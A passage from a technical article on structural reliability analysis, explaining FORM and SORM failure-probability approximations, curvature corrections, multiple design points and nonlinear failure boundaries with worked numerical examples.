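This is a Laplace approximation, the standard way to estimate an integral whose value comes almost entirely from the region around one peak, here the design point. A small step $v_i$ along the surface raises the squared distance from the origin from $\beta^2$ to about $\beta^2 + (1 + \beta\kappa_i)v_i^2$. If $1 + \beta\kappa_i$ is small, the distance hardly grows, so many failure points are almost as probable as the design point, and the correction factor is large.

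For the parabola, the slope at the design point is 2.841 and the second derivative is −1, so

$$\kappa = \frac{-1}{(1 + 2.841^2)^{3/2}} = -0.0366$$

Then $\beta\kappa = -0.106$ and the correction factor is $0.894^{-1/2} = 1.058$. SORM gives $0.00183 \times 1.058 = 0.00194$. Numerical integration over the failure points to the left of the parabola's top gives 0.00196, so FORM is 6% too low for this side and SORM 1%. (The total failure probability is 0.0030, because the right-hand branch contributes as well.)

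In Zhao and Ono's example, the surface bends the other way, with a radius of curvature of 3.71 at the design point. The correction factor of 0.770 lowers the estimate from 0.00536 to 0.00412, which is within 3% of the exact value.

### What "asymptotically exact" promises

Engineers often describe SORM as asymptotically exact. This means that if we start with a failure region whose nearest point is at distance 1 from the origin and scale it up by a factor of $\beta$, the ratio of Breitung's formula to the true probability tends to 1 as $\beta$ grows. The ratio is a better measure than the absolute error, which can be tiny even for a very poor estimate because the probability tends to zero.

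Enlarging a surface also flattens it, but this does not make FORM exact. The curvatures shrink in proportion to $1/\beta$, so every product $\beta\kappa_i$ stays the same, and so does the factor that FORM leaves out. Breitung wrote in his 1984 abstract that the quadratic expansion gives an asymptotic approximation, while the linear one may leave large relative errors.

*The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives an example with a known exact answer. The system fails when $u_1u_2 \ge \beta^2/2$, a region with two mirror-image branches, each with its own design point at distance $\beta$. At both points $\beta\kappa = 1$, so the correction factor is $1/\sqrt{2}$. Summed over both branches, the FORM estimate is $2\Phi(-\beta)$ and the SORM estimate is $\sqrt{2}\,\Phi(-\beta)$. The exact probability is $K_0(\beta^2/2)/\pi$, where $K_0$ is a Bessel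 function.

| $\beta$ | Exact | FORM | SORM | FORM error | SORM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.317 | 0.224 | +8% | −24% |
| 2 | 0.0363 | 0.0455 | 0.0322 | +26% | −11% |
| 3 | $2.04 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2.70 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.91 \times 10^{-3}$ | +33% | −6% |
| 4 | $4.66 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.33 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.48 \times 10^{-5}$ | +36% | −4% |
| 5 | $4.16 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5.73 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4.05 \times 10^{-7}$ | +38% | −3% |

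SORM improves steadily, while FORM's error grows towards 41%. At $\beta = 1$, though, FORM is the better of the two.

The limit theorem gives no bound on the error at any particular $\beta$, so an engineer whose structure has a reliability index of perhaps 3 or 4 cannot use it to judge whether that is large enough for their failure surface. Here the error was a few per cent, but another shape might need a much larger $\beta$ to do as well. The theorem also assumes that the surface grows without changing shape, whereas strengthening a real structure usually changes the shape too.

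### Better formulas for the same surface

Adhikari (2004), in *Reliability Analysis Using Parabolic Failure Surface Approximation*, separates two sources of error that remain once the inputs are standard normal. The first is replacing the true surface with a quadratic one. The second is calculating the probability beyond that quadratic surface, for which Breitung's formula is also approximate. Most later work has dealt with the second.

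Hohenbichler and Rackwitz made the simplest improvement in 1988. Breitung's derivation treats the normal tail as falling at the rate $\beta$, but its exact rate of fall at $\beta$ is $\psi = \varphi(\beta)/\Phi(-\beta)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Using that instead gives

$$p \approx \Phi(-\beta) \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} (1 + \psi\kappa_i)^{-1/2}$$

Adhikari shows that $\psi$ expands as $\beta + 1/\beta - 2/\beta^3 + \ldots$, and Breitung's formula keeps only the first term. At $\beta = 3$, $\psi$ is 3.28. In Zhao and Ono's lognormal example, replacing $\beta$ with $\psi$ in Breitung's formula alone moves the estimate from 0.00412 to 0.00402, which matches the exact answer to three digits.

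Tvedt had added two correction terms to Breitung's formula in 1983. Write $P(t)$ for the product of $(1 + t\kappa_i)^{-1/2}$ over all the curvatures, and $w$ for $\beta\Phi(-\beta) - \varphi(\beta)$. Then

$$p \approx \Phi(-\beta)P(\beta) + w\,[P(\beta) - P(\beta + 1)] + (\beta + 1)\,w\,[P(\beta) - \mathrm{Re}\,P(\beta + \sqrt{-1})]$$

where Re takes the real part of a complex number.

Zhao and Ono replace all the principal curvatures with their average. The surface becomes a round bowl whose height depends only on the sum of the squares of the sideways coordinates. That sum has a chi-squared distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom, so only a single integral remains. They also fitted a closed formula to the results of many such integrals by trial and error, so engineers can skip the integration.

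On the parabola, all three methods give 0.00195, which is also the exact probability beyond the fitted quadratic curve. The gap to 0.00196 arises because the fitted curve differs from the true boundary, so more accurate integration cannot remove it.

The formulas differ more on harder surfaces. Zhao and Ono compared theirs with four others at $\beta = 2$, on a surface that bends away from the origin with a radius of 10 in every direction. Tvedt's formula gave values that could not be probabilities beyond 30 inputs, and a series formula by Cai and Elishakoff did so beyond 16. When the curvatures had mixed signs, every formula they tried had significant errors, including their own, which uses the average curvature and so lets opposite curvatures cancel. With $\beta = 2$ and curvatures of 0.3 and −0.3, the average is zero and their method returns the FORM value, whereas Breitung's formula gives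 a correction factor of 1.25.

### When the correction blows up

Breitung's correction factor goes to infinity as $\beta\kappa_i$ approaches −1. At −1, the surface bends as tightly as a sphere around the origin that passes through the design point, so moving along the surface does not increase the distance from the origin to second order. Below −1, the formula requires the square root of a negative number. This can't happen at a true local minimum of the distance, as *Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory* (2020) explains, so it can show that the search for the design point failed. For example, at the false design point $(0, 5)$ of the symmetric parabola, $\kappa = -1$ and $1 + \beta\kappa = -4$.

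Values slightly above −1 are more likely to mislead, because the formula still returns a number. Suppose a system with two inputs is safe inside a circle whose nearest edge is 3 from the origin. The circle's centre is a distance $d$ from the origin in the opposite direction, so the radius is $3 + d$. FORM gives a failure probability of 0.00135 for every such circle.

| $d$ | $\beta\kappa$ | Breitung | Hohenbichler and Rackwitz | Exact |
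|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | 0.00270 | 0.00319 | 0.00289 |
| 0.3 | −0.909 | 0.00448 | 0.0189 | 0.00542 |
| 0.03 | −0.990 | 0.0136 | undefined | 0.0102 |
| 0.003 | −0.999 | 0.0427 | undefined | 0.0110 |
| 0 | −1 | infinite | undefined | 0.0111 |

The exact probability levels off at 0.0111 while Breitung's formula keeps rising. The refinement fails sooner. At $d = 0.3$ it is 3.5 times too high, while Breitung's formula is 17% too low. The OpenTURNS documentation page *SORM approximation* gives the condition for the Hohenbichler and Rackwitz formula as $1 + \psi\kappa_i > 0$ in every direction. For Tvedt's formula, the condition is $1 + (1 + \beta)\kappa_i > 0$, which already rules out the first row of the table. Since $\psi$ and $1 + \beta$ are both larger than $\beta$, these formulas cover a narrower range of surfaces that bend towards the origin than Breitung's does.

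### The cost of curvature

To get the principal curvatures, the engineer needs the matrix of second derivatives of $g$ at the design point. After dividing it by $\|\nabla g\|$ and rotating it to the new axes, they delete the row and column along $\alpha$. The eigenvalues of the remaining matrix are the $\kappa_i$. The full matrix has $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries, which is 20,100 for the soil slope's 200 inputs. If each entry takes at least one run of a finite element model, computing the curvatures takes far more runs than the search did.

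The search for the design point provides some of the curvature information, because the curvature sets how fast the sideways error shrinks in the late HL-RF steps. Der Kiureghian and De Stefano based a method on this in 1991. According to Zhao and Ono, the search also gives the largest curvature, and the others follow in decreasing order of size, so the engineer can stop once the rest are too small to matter.

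Zhao and Ono's alternative needs no derivatives. They fit a quadratic function to $g$ at $2n + 1$ points (a central point and two more along each axis), find the design point of the fitted function, and repeat the fit there. In the lognormal example, this converges in four rounds and gives 0.00401. With 200 inputs, each round would take 401 runs.

Spacing the points out also protects against numerical noise. One of Der Kiureghian's test functions adds ripples of the form $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a linear $g$. The ripples hardly move the surface, but their second derivatives reach 1,000, so a curvature computed at a single point would be meaningless. Zhao and Ono recommend placing the points between 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations from the centre.

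The fitted function takes little computation partly because it leaves out products of different inputs, but without them it can miss the curvature altogether. In Breitung's example, $g = \beta^2/2 - u_1u_2$ is linear in each input when the other is held fixed. A fit at the design point would therefore have no curvature and give the FORM answer, which is up to 41% too high.

### The same formulas in mathematics and physics

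Mathematicians and physicists arrived at these approximations by other routes. Large deviation theory, a branch of probability, studies how quickly the probabilities of rare events shrink. For standard normal inputs, its basic result is that

$$\frac{\ln p}{\beta^2/2} \to -1$$

as the event becomes rarer. This settles only the exponent. The expressions $e^{-\beta^2/2}$, $\Phi(-\beta)$ and Breitung's formula all satisfy it, though for the parabola they give 0.0147, 0.00183 and 0.00194. To choose between them, one needs the factor in front of the exponential. *Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory* derives that factor from the curvature and arrives at SORM.

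Physicists call the most probable way for a rare event to happen an instanton, and the curvature factor a one-loop correction. In *Scalability of the second-order reliability method for stochastic differential equations*, Schorlepp and Grafke (2025) treat the physics and engineering terms as names for the same approximation. When the failure region is complicated, they recommend the approximation as a first step rather than a replacement for sampling.

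The formulas in *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) match those of FORM and SORM term by term. The paper studies electricity grids, where a combination of loads can become so heavy that no stable operating state exists. It computes the most probable such combination, called the instanton, and its rate function $I$, which for normally distributed loads is half the squared distance from the mean in standardised units. The instanton is therefore the design point, and $\sqrt{2I}$ is $\beta$. The first-order formula, $\Phi(-\sqrt{2I})$, is identical to FORM's, and the eigenvalues in the second-order formula correspond to the principal curvatures in SORM.

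The paper tests both on a grid with one generator and one load, described by two uncertain numbers. The collapse boundary is a parabola with a convex safe region, so FORM has to be too low. Shrinking the uncertainty in steps makes collapse rarer without changing the shape of the boundary, just as in the definition of asymptotic exactness. Four of the ten steps are:

| Reference probability | FORM | SORM | FORM error | SORM error |
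|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.254 | 0.216 | 0.238 | −15% | −6% |
| 0.0422 | 0.0376 | 0.0413 | −11% | −2% |
| $5.52 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5.04 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5.54 \times 10^{-4}$ | −9% | +0.3% |
| $4.03 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.68 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4.05 \times 10^{-7}$ | −9% | +0.4% |

The ratio of SORM to FORM is 1.10 in every row because $\beta\kappa$ stays at −0.17. FORM's error settles at about 9%, and SORM's nearly disappears.

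A larger test has five nodes and six uncertain loads. In its rarest case, with a probability near $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$, FORM falls 13% below the reference and SORM falls 5% below it. The reference comes from 3,000 weighted samples and has a sampling error of about 5%, which could explain SORM's entire gap. On a 118-node grid with ten uncertain inputs, finding the instanton takes 2.3 seconds and computing the curvatures takes another 2.0. The curvatures take so little time because the second derivatives come directly from the grid equations.

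The large deviation version extends the method in one respect, by handling loads that follow a mixture of several normal distributions without first transforming them to standard normal space. It finds one instanton for the whole mixture, applies the formulas to each component and adds up the results. In the two-number test, the largest error falls from 13% at first order to 5% at second.

The 2020 paper and Schorlepp and Grafke both assume a single most probable failure point, so their formulas are inaccurate for the same surfaces as SORM. Agreement between the three fields is therefore not independent evidence that an estimate is right.

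## When there are several ways to fail

FORM and SORM use the shape of the failure surface around a single design point. If the surface also comes close to the origin somewhere else, the estimate leaves out the probability of failure there. This is common in real structures. A frame might collapse because it leans sideways or because its beam folds in the middle, and each mechanism has its own design point.

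### The other half of the parabola

The offset parabola of the previous sections, $g = 5 - u_2 - 0.5(u_1 - 0.1)^2$, is a standard test of this problem from *Multiple design points in first and second-order reliability*, a 1998 paper by Der Kiureghian and Dakessian. The local minimum on its right-hand branch, at $(2.916, 1.036)$, is a second design point, 3.094 from the origin against 2.906 for the first. Applying the formulas at each point gives:

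| Design points used | FORM | SORM (Breitung's formula) |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.00183 | 0.00194 |
| Second only | 0.00099 | 0.00105 |
| Both | 0.00282 | 0.00299 |

With $10^8$ Monte Carlo samples, Papaioannou and Straub get a failure probability of 0.00302. With only the first point, FORM is 39% too low and SORM is 36% too low. With both points, the errors fall to 7% for FORM and 1% for SORM. The curvature at the first point describes only the surface nearby, so it can't account for a second branch more than five units away.

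The output of a one-point analysis doesn't reveal the error. The search has converged to a point on the surface, and that point is the nearest failure point. The curvature correction is only 6%, which suggests that FORM is nearly right. Barranco-Cicilia, Castro-Prates de Lima and Sudati-Sagrilo (2009), in *Structural Reliability Analysis of Limit State Functions With Multiple Design Points*, point out that algorithms such as HL-RF find one design point without showing whether there are others. An engineer can see the second branch by plotting the surface when there are two inputs, but can't plot it when there are twenty.

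Not all software can handle several design points. The Ansys manual requires for FORM that "The design point must be unique", but the user can't check this from the result. CEA, the French atomic energy commission, notes in the documentation for its Uranie program that FORM and SORM with several design points are not available. *FERUM 4.1 User's Guide* (Bourinet, 2010) describes a program that offers both the one-point and several-point versions, and calls the one-point result for the parabola "not valid".

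### Combining the points

Once engineers have several design points, they treat each one as a component of a series system, which fails if any of its components fails. The tangent plane at point $i$ gives the approximate failure condition $\alpha_i \cdot u \ge \beta_i$. The probability that at least one of $m$ such conditions holds is

$$p \approx 1 - \Phi_m(\beta_1, \ldots, \beta_m; R)$$

Here $\Phi_m$ is the probability that $m$ jointly normal variables all stay below their respective $\beta_i$. The matrix $R$ contains their correlations. Each correlation $\rho_{ij} = \alpha_i \cdot \alpha_j$ is the cosine of the angle between the directions to design points $i$ and $j$.

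For two points, this is the sum of the two FORM probabilities minus the probability $P_{12}$ that both conditions hold. The parabola's design points are in nearly opposite directions, with $\rho = -0.78$. The two half-planes overlap only at distances of 9 or more from the origin, so $P_{12}$ is negligible and the two FORM probabilities can be added.

When the directions are similar, the overlap matters. Trần and Staat, in *Uncertain Multimode Failure and Limit Analysis of Shells*, analyse a frame made of three thick plates, with an uncertain horizontal load, vertical load and yield strength. It can sway sideways, fold along the middle of its top plate, or do both in a combined mechanism:

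| Mechanism | $\beta$ | FORM | SORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sway | 3.083 | 0.00102 | 0.00103 |
| Combined | 3.240 | 0.00060 | 0.00110 |
| Beam | 3.461 | 0.00027 | 0.00017 |

The three FORM probabilities add up to 0.00189, but this counts some failures twice. The directions for sway and the combined mechanism have a correlation of 0.88, and both conditions hold with probability 0.00030. To correct for this, Trần and Staat use bounds that Ditlevsen published in 1979, which need only the overlaps between pairs. For three mechanisms, in decreasing order of probability, they are

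$$P_1 + \max(0, P_2 - P_{12}) + \max(0, P_3 - P_{13} - P_{23}) \ \le\ p\ \le\ P_1 + (P_2 - P_{12}) + \big(P_3 - \max(P_{13}, P_{23})\big)$$

The lower bound subtracts every overlap with an earlier mechanism, and the upper bound subtracts only the largest. With $P_{13} = 0.00004$ and $P_{23} = 0.00016$, the result is between 0.00140 and 0.00143, so the sway mechanism alone underestimates it by more than a quarter. The bounds are narrow, but they do not account for the difference between the three half-spaces and the true failure region.

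Barranco-Cicilia and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation to check estimates for a similar frame made of bars, which has the same three mechanisms and seven uncertain inputs. Its design points are at distances of 2.71, 2.88 and 3.44. The nearest one alone gives a failure probability of 0.00336, which is 30% below the simulated value of 0.00478. All three together give 0.00464, which is 3% below it.

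The formula for $m$ points becomes harder to evaluate as $m$ grows, because $\Phi_m$ is an integral in $m$ dimensions. For another frame, with four strongly correlated mechanisms, Papaioannou and Straub needed $10^8$ random samples to get a stable value. These samples take little computing time because they don't require running the structural model. The combined FORM estimate was $5.57 \times 10^{-4}$, compared with $5.32 \times 10^{-4}$ from Monte Carlo.

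Some structures fail only when several components have failed together, as when two cables can each carry the whole load. For these parallel systems, it is better to place the tangent planes at the nearest point where all the components fail at once. Suppose two independent components each have $\beta = 3$. The exact probability that both fail is $\Phi(-3)^2$, or $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$. The nearest joint failure point is $(3, 3)$, at a distance of 4.24. Using a separate plane for each component gives the exact probability, but treating that point as an ordinary design point with a single plane gives $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, about six times the exact value.

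### How large the error can become

In both three-mechanism frames, the nearest point accounts for most of the combined FORM estimate, which limits the error from ignoring the others. The error can be far larger when many design points are about equally close. Suppose that a system has $n$ independent standard normal inputs and fails if any of them exceeds 5 in size, in either direction. The safe region is then a box with $2n$ flat faces, and the centre of each face is a design point with $\beta = 5$. The exact failure probability is

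$$p = 1 - \big(1 - 2\Phi(-5)\big)^n \approx 2n\,\Phi(-5)$$

One-point FORM gives $\Phi(-5) = 2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ for any number of inputs. With $n = 100$, the true probability is $5.7 \times 10^{-5}$, about 200 times higher, which corresponds to a reliability index of 3.86 instead of 5. SORM gives the same answer as FORM because the faces have no curvature. The importance measures are also wrong, because $\alpha$ assigns all the importance to one input even though all 100 matter equally.

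An ordinary chain comes close to this. Suppose 100 links carry the same uncertain load, and their strengths are independent, each with the same distribution as the strength of the rope in the first section. Each link has $\beta = 4$ and fails with probability $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The probability that at least one link fails is $2.8 \times 10^{-3}$, which is 88 times as high. The factor is below 100 because the links share a load, so a very heavy load can break several at once.

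An engineer would see that a chain has 100 links and combine their failure probabilities. Multiple failure modes are easier to overlook when a finite element program returns a single number, such as the smallest safety margin of any member. The limit-state function is then the minimum of many functions, and a search that follows its slope to one weak member doesn't show how many others could fail.

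A problem with only one failure criterion can also have multiple design points. A tuned mass damper is a heavy weight on springs that reduces a building's vibrations, and it works well only if its frequency is close to the building's own. The building can therefore vibrate too much if it is either stiffer or more flexible than the designer assumed. *Treatment of Multiple Design Points in Reliability Methods* (1998) examines a ten-storey building with such a damper and finds that more than one design point contributes significantly to the failure probability. Au, Papadimitriou and Beck (1999) report the same for structures with tuned mass dampers in *Reliability of Uncertain Dynamical Systems with Multiple Design Points*.

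### When the nearest point matters less

Keeping only the design point nearest the origin can be a mistake, because a more distant one may belong to a more probable failure mode. In Trần and Staat's results, the combined mechanism is farther from the origin than sway, but SORM gives it a slightly higher probability, 0.00110 against 0.00103, because the surface there bends towards the origin. The combined estimate of 0.00140 to 0.00143 uses only the tangent planes, so it doesn't include this curvature correction.

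The same reversal occurs when the surface bends sharply away at the nearest point and is flat at a more distant one. Suppose that a system with four inputs fails in either of two regions:

$$u_4 \ge 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(u_1^2 + u_2^2 + u_3^2\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad u_4 \le -3.5$$

The first region has its design point at distance 3, with a curvature of 1 in each of three directions. Breitung's correction factor is $(1 + 3)^{-3/2} = 1/8$, so SORM gives $\Phi(-3)/8 = 1.7 \times 10^{-4}$. The second region is farther away, at distance 3.5, but its boundary is a plane, so its probability is exactly $\Phi(-3.5) = 2.3 \times 10^{-4}$. SORM applied only at the nearest point therefore leaves out more than half of the failure probability.

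FORM at that same point gives $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$, more than three times the true total of about $3.7 \times 10^{-4}$, even though it ignores the second region.

*Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* contains a more extreme case. The failure boundary is a sine wave added to a sloping line, which produces several practically separate failure regions. The nearest design point is at $\beta = 4.367$, so FORM gives $6.29 \times 10^{-6}$, about five times the correct probability of $1.217 \times 10^{-6}$. Adding the other design points to the FORM calculation could not lower this estimate, because the probability of landing in at least one of several half-spaces is never lower than the probability of landing in the first.

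### Searching for more points

Restarting the search from several points may not find the other design points, and the way the engineer writes $g$ can also affect which point a search reaches. Breitung considers a system with two independent components that fails if $u_1 > 5$ or $u_2 < -4$. If $g$ is the smaller of $5 - u_1$ and $4 + u_2$, HL-RF goes from the origin to $(0, -4)$, the correct design point. Doubling the second expression to $2(4 + u_2)$ doesn't change the failure surface or the reliability index, which Hasofer and Lind intended to be independent of how $g$ is written. But the first expression is now the smaller one at the origin, so the search goes to $(5, 0)$ and stops. FORM then gives $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ instead of $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, an estimate about 110 times too low.

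Der Kiureghian and Dakessian's method stops the search from returning to points that it has already found. Around each such point $u_i^*$, it adds a bulge to the limit-state function. OpenTURNS's *MultiFORM* gives its form as

$$B_i(u) = s_i\big(r_i^2 - \|u - u_i^*\|^2\big)^2$$

This applies within a distance $r_i$ of the point, and the bulge is zero beyond that. The number $s_i$ sets its height. The bulge makes the area around the old design point appear safe, so the next search, which uses $g + B_1$, has to look for a failure point elsewhere. If it finds one, the algorithm adds a second bulge there and searches again. Afterwards the engineer removes the bulges, applies FORM or SORM to the original surface at each point, and combines the results as a series system.

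For the parabola, Bourinet uses a radius of 1.1 times $\beta$, or about 3.2. The second design point is 5.7 from the first, well outside the bulge, but the bulge reaches the origin, where its slope directs the next search away from the first point. OpenTURNS's *Use the FORM algorithm in case of several design points* runs the multiple-point search on the same parabola, finds both points and returns a combined probability of 0.00282.

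The bulges can also create false design points around their edges. After finding the three mechanisms of the plate frame, Trần and Staat continued the search and got a fourth point, with $\beta = 3.307$. This point is closer to the origin than the real design point of the beam mechanism, so it could not be identified as false from its distance alone. But it was 1.218 from the first design point, just inside the bulge there, which had a radius of 1.233. A fifth point was inside two other bulges. They rejected both points and stopped, following the rule that a search usually ends at a false point only when no real ones are left.

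Barranco-Cicilia and colleagues use random steps instead of slopes for the first stage. Their algorithm starts from the origin and repeatedly tries a random move, accepting it only if the new point is a failure point with a higher probability density than the current one. After finding an approximate design point, it excludes a ball around that point and starts again. HL-RF then refines each result. For the seven-input frame, 100 random trials located the points well enough for HL-RF to find all three exactly. Random steps alone would have taken $10^7$ to $10^8$ trials to reach the same precision.

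### An incomplete list

Both methods require the engineer to choose a radius without knowing how far apart the design points are. Barranco-Cicilia and colleagues exclude a ball of radius 3 around each point for the parabola and a ball of radius 1 for the frame. The design points for the frame's first two mechanisms are only about 1.6 apart, so a radius of 3 would have excluded the second mechanism from the search. Bulges have the same problem. Trần and Staat set the radius to 0.4 times $\beta$, because the factor of 1.1 that works for the parabola would have produced a bulge covering the design point of the combined mechanism. A small radius avoids this but leaves more of the surface near the old point exposed, so the search is more likely to return there.

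The stopping rule is also uncertain. Trần and Staat base it on practical experience, and it can fail if a search ends at a false point while a real one remains elsewhere. According to OpenTURNS, its multiple-point algorithm may fail or return an incomplete list of points. Papaioannou and Straub recommend the series-system formula for multiple design points only if all the relevant ones can be identified.

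An engineer who can list a frame's collapse mechanisms knows how many design points to expect. Random sampling can reveal regions that the search missed. However, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) show in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that some sampling methods can also lose the dominant failure region. For certain neural networks, an exact solver can prove that the list of design points is complete, but a search cannot prove this if $g$ is known only from finite element runs at selected points. The missing points can dominate the answer even when every point on the list is correct. In the 100-input box, an engineer who stopped after finding 20 of the 200 design points would get a failure probability that is a tenth of the correct value.

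## When the failure boundary is strongly nonlinear

An engineer who has found every design point can still get a poor estimate, because both methods extrapolate from the boundary's shape at those points. The failure probability also depends on the boundary's shape out to one or two units on either side of each point, since the coordinates perpendicular to the line from the origin to the design point are standard normal variables.

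### Sharp curvature

According to Breitung's correction factor, if the boundary has only one nonzero principal curvature $\kappa$, FORM overestimates the failure probability by a factor of two at $\beta\kappa = 3$, where the boundary bends away from the origin, and underestimates it by a factor of two at $\beta\kappa = -0.75$, where the boundary bends towards the origin. For $\beta = 3$, these curvatures correspond to radii of 1 and 4. A fairly gentle bend towards the origin therefore causes as large an error as a sharp bend away from it, and the error is more dangerous because FORM then underestimates the failure probability.

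The transformation to standard normal space can produce such bends by itself. Zhao and Ono list results for sums of independent exponential variables, each with mean 1, where the system fails if the sum is too large or too small. With two variables the boundary is a straight line in the original units, and the sum has a known distribution, so the exact answer is available. Converting the reliability indices to probabilities gives:

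| Failure when the sum is | Exact probability | FORM | SORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 6.43 | $1.0 \times 10^{-2}$ | 1.8 times too low | 25% too high |
| above 11.8 | $9.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.2 times too low | 31% too high |
| above 16.7 | $9.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2.5 times too low | 33% too high |
| below 0.148 | $1.0 \times 10^{-2}$ | 1.9 times too high | 1% too low |
| below 0.0141 | $9.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.6 times too high | 4% too low |
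| below 0.0014 | $9.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3.2 times too high | 6% too low |

With five variables and the same middle probability, FORM underestimates the probability of large sums by a factor of 9 and overestimates the probability of small sums by a factor of 11.

FORM becomes less accurate here as failure becomes rarer. Der Kiureghian (2024), in *Time-Variant Reliability Analysis by FORM and SORM*, states that FORM tends to be more accurate for small probabilities, but that requires $\beta\kappa$ to shrink towards zero. For the small sums, $\beta\kappa$ grows from 2.4 to 10.

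SORM can be inaccurate even when its paraboloid fits the surface well. Barbato, Gu and Conte give an example with three inputs in *New Multidimensional Visualization Technique for Limit-State Surfaces in Nonlinear Finite-Element Reliability Analysis*. The design point is 0.71 from the origin, and $\beta\kappa$ is 1 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Importance sampling gives a failure probability of 0.1285. FORM gives 0.240, which is 87% too high, and Breitung's formula gives 0.165, which is 29% too high. Integrating numerically over the fitted paraboloid gives about 0.128, so nearly all of SORM's error comes from using Breitung's formula, which assumes a large $\beta$, when $\beta$ is only 0.71.

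### Slices through the surface of a structure

When a structure has too many inputs to plot the whole limit-state surface, Barbato and colleagues plot slices through it. Each slice is a plane containing the line from the origin to the design point and one of the surface's principal directions, starting with the direction of strongest curvature. In each slice, the engineer can compare the true boundary with FORM's straight line and SORM's parabola.

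They applied this to a two-storey concrete frame with 14 random inputs, 13 for the materials and one for the sideways load. The frame fails when its roof moves more than 144 mm. The strongest curvature gives a $\beta\kappa$ of only −0.046, and in the first slice the three curves almost coincide. Tracing the true boundary there took 58 finite element runs. FORM gives a failure probability of 0.0203, SORM 0.0209 and Monte Carlo simulation 0.0221, so FORM is 8% too low. An earlier analysis of this frame, *A New Hybrid Reliability Analysis Method* by Barbato, Gu and Conte (2008), gives the same FORM value but a reference value of 0.0262, which makes the error 23%.

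The results were much worse for a simple model of a single-storey steel frame in an earthquake. Barbato and colleagues represent five seconds of random ground shaking with 500 normal variables, and the frame fails when its roof moves more than 48 mm. The most probable ground motion that causes failure at the five-second mark is gentle until the last tenth of a second and then very strong. The frame responds almost linearly until then and strongly nonlinearly afterwards. At this design point, $\beta$ is 3.41 and $\beta\kappa$ is 18, 3.9 and 1.1 in the three most curved directions.

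They call the FORM-based failure probability over the five seconds "remarkably inaccurate" compared with Monte Carlo simulation. They attribute most of the error to the shape of the boundary, although the calculation also assumes that separate crossings of the 48 mm limit are independent. The size of the eight curvatures they list supports that attribution, because putting them into Breitung's formula would divide FORM's probability of exceeding the limit at five seconds by about 15.

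Der Kiureghian points out that in problems like this the boundary tends to be flat in most directions, because the shaking at the design point is close to zero except near the end. The steel frame's boundary fits this pattern, curving strongly in only three of 500 directions, but those three are enough to make the estimate badly wrong.

Koduru and Haukaas (2010), in *Feasibility of FORM in finite element reliability analysis*, also treat static and dynamic problems separately. For static problems, they list hypotheses to help engineers recognise pitfalls and find remedies. For dynamic problems, which bring additional difficulties, they propose defining failure by a response that accumulates over the whole earthquake.

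### Kinks

The boundary has a kink where one failure mechanism takes over from another. If either mechanism alone causes failure, FORM and SORM extend one face of the boundary past the kink and miss failures that lie only beyond the other face, so both underestimate the failure probability. For example, if the two faces are planes, each at distance 3 from the origin, with normals 55° apart, the failure probability is 0.00257, but FORM and SORM both give 0.00135. OpenTURNS's *Benchmark the reliability solvers on the problems* lists the same three values for a test problem called RP33. Treating the planes as a series system removes the error.

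If failure requires both mechanisms, the corner points towards the origin and its tip can be the design point. This happened with the earlier pair of components that had to fail together, where approximating the boundary with a single plane gave a failure probability about six times too high.

SORM can't be applied at a sharp tip because the curvature there is undefined. Rounding the tip makes the curvature finite, but the SORM estimate then depends mostly on the radius of the rounding. Suppose two perpendicular planes are equally far from the origin and meet in a rounded tip at distance 3. With a radius of 0.1, the exact probability is $3.3 \times 10^{-4}$ and Breitung's formula gives $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$. With a radius of 0.01, the exact probability is $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$ and the formula gives $0.8 \times 10^{-4}$. The smooth material models that help a search converge can therefore produce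 a curvature that is a poor guide to the failure probability.

### Flat at the design point

Some boundaries have no curvature at the design point and bend only further out. An example is

$$g = 2 - u_2 + 256u_1^4$$

The nearest failure point is $(0, 2)$. The second derivative with respect to $u_1$ is zero there, so SORM makes no correction and both methods give $\Phi(-2) = 0.0228$. But the boundary turns steeply away from the origin on either side of that point, leaving a narrow failure region with a probability of 0.0032, so both estimates are about seven times too high. A gentler version, $g = 2.5 - u_2 + 1.5u_1^4$, has a failure probability of 0.0029, and both methods give 0.0062. These results match OpenTURNS's figures for problems RP31 and RP24.

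Agreement between FORM and SORM is therefore no evidence that either is right. SORM is still asymptotically exact for the first example, but its error falls to 10% only when the failure region is enlarged until $\beta$ reaches about 200.

If the boundary bends towards the origin instead, both methods underestimate the failure probability. For $g = 3 - u_2 - 0.01u_1^4$, they give 0.00135, while the exact value is 0.00167. The error is smaller because the design point is the closest point on the boundary to the origin, so the boundary can't bend sharply inwards.

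Fitting a higher-order curve can solve the problem. Barbato and colleagues (2008) evaluate $g$ at five points spread over two units along the most curved direction and fit a fourth-order polynomial. They treat $g$ as linear in the other directions and then sample from this approximation, which takes little computing time. For the concrete frame, this gives 0.0264, compared with the reference value of 0.0262. It takes 2.6 times as long as FORM, while the reference took about 1,100 times as long. However, they choose which directions to examine by the curvature at the design point, so in a problem with many inputs they would miss a direction in which the boundary is flat there but bends farther away.

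### Islands of failure

A failure region can also be an island surrounded by safe conditions, for instance if a machine vibrates too much only within a narrow range of speeds and loads. FORM replaces the island with everything beyond a plane, so it is too high. SORM's parabola is narrower, but it also extends to infinity. With two inputs and a circular island whose nearest edge is 3 from the origin, the results are:

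| Radius of island | Exact | FORM | SORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | $13.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
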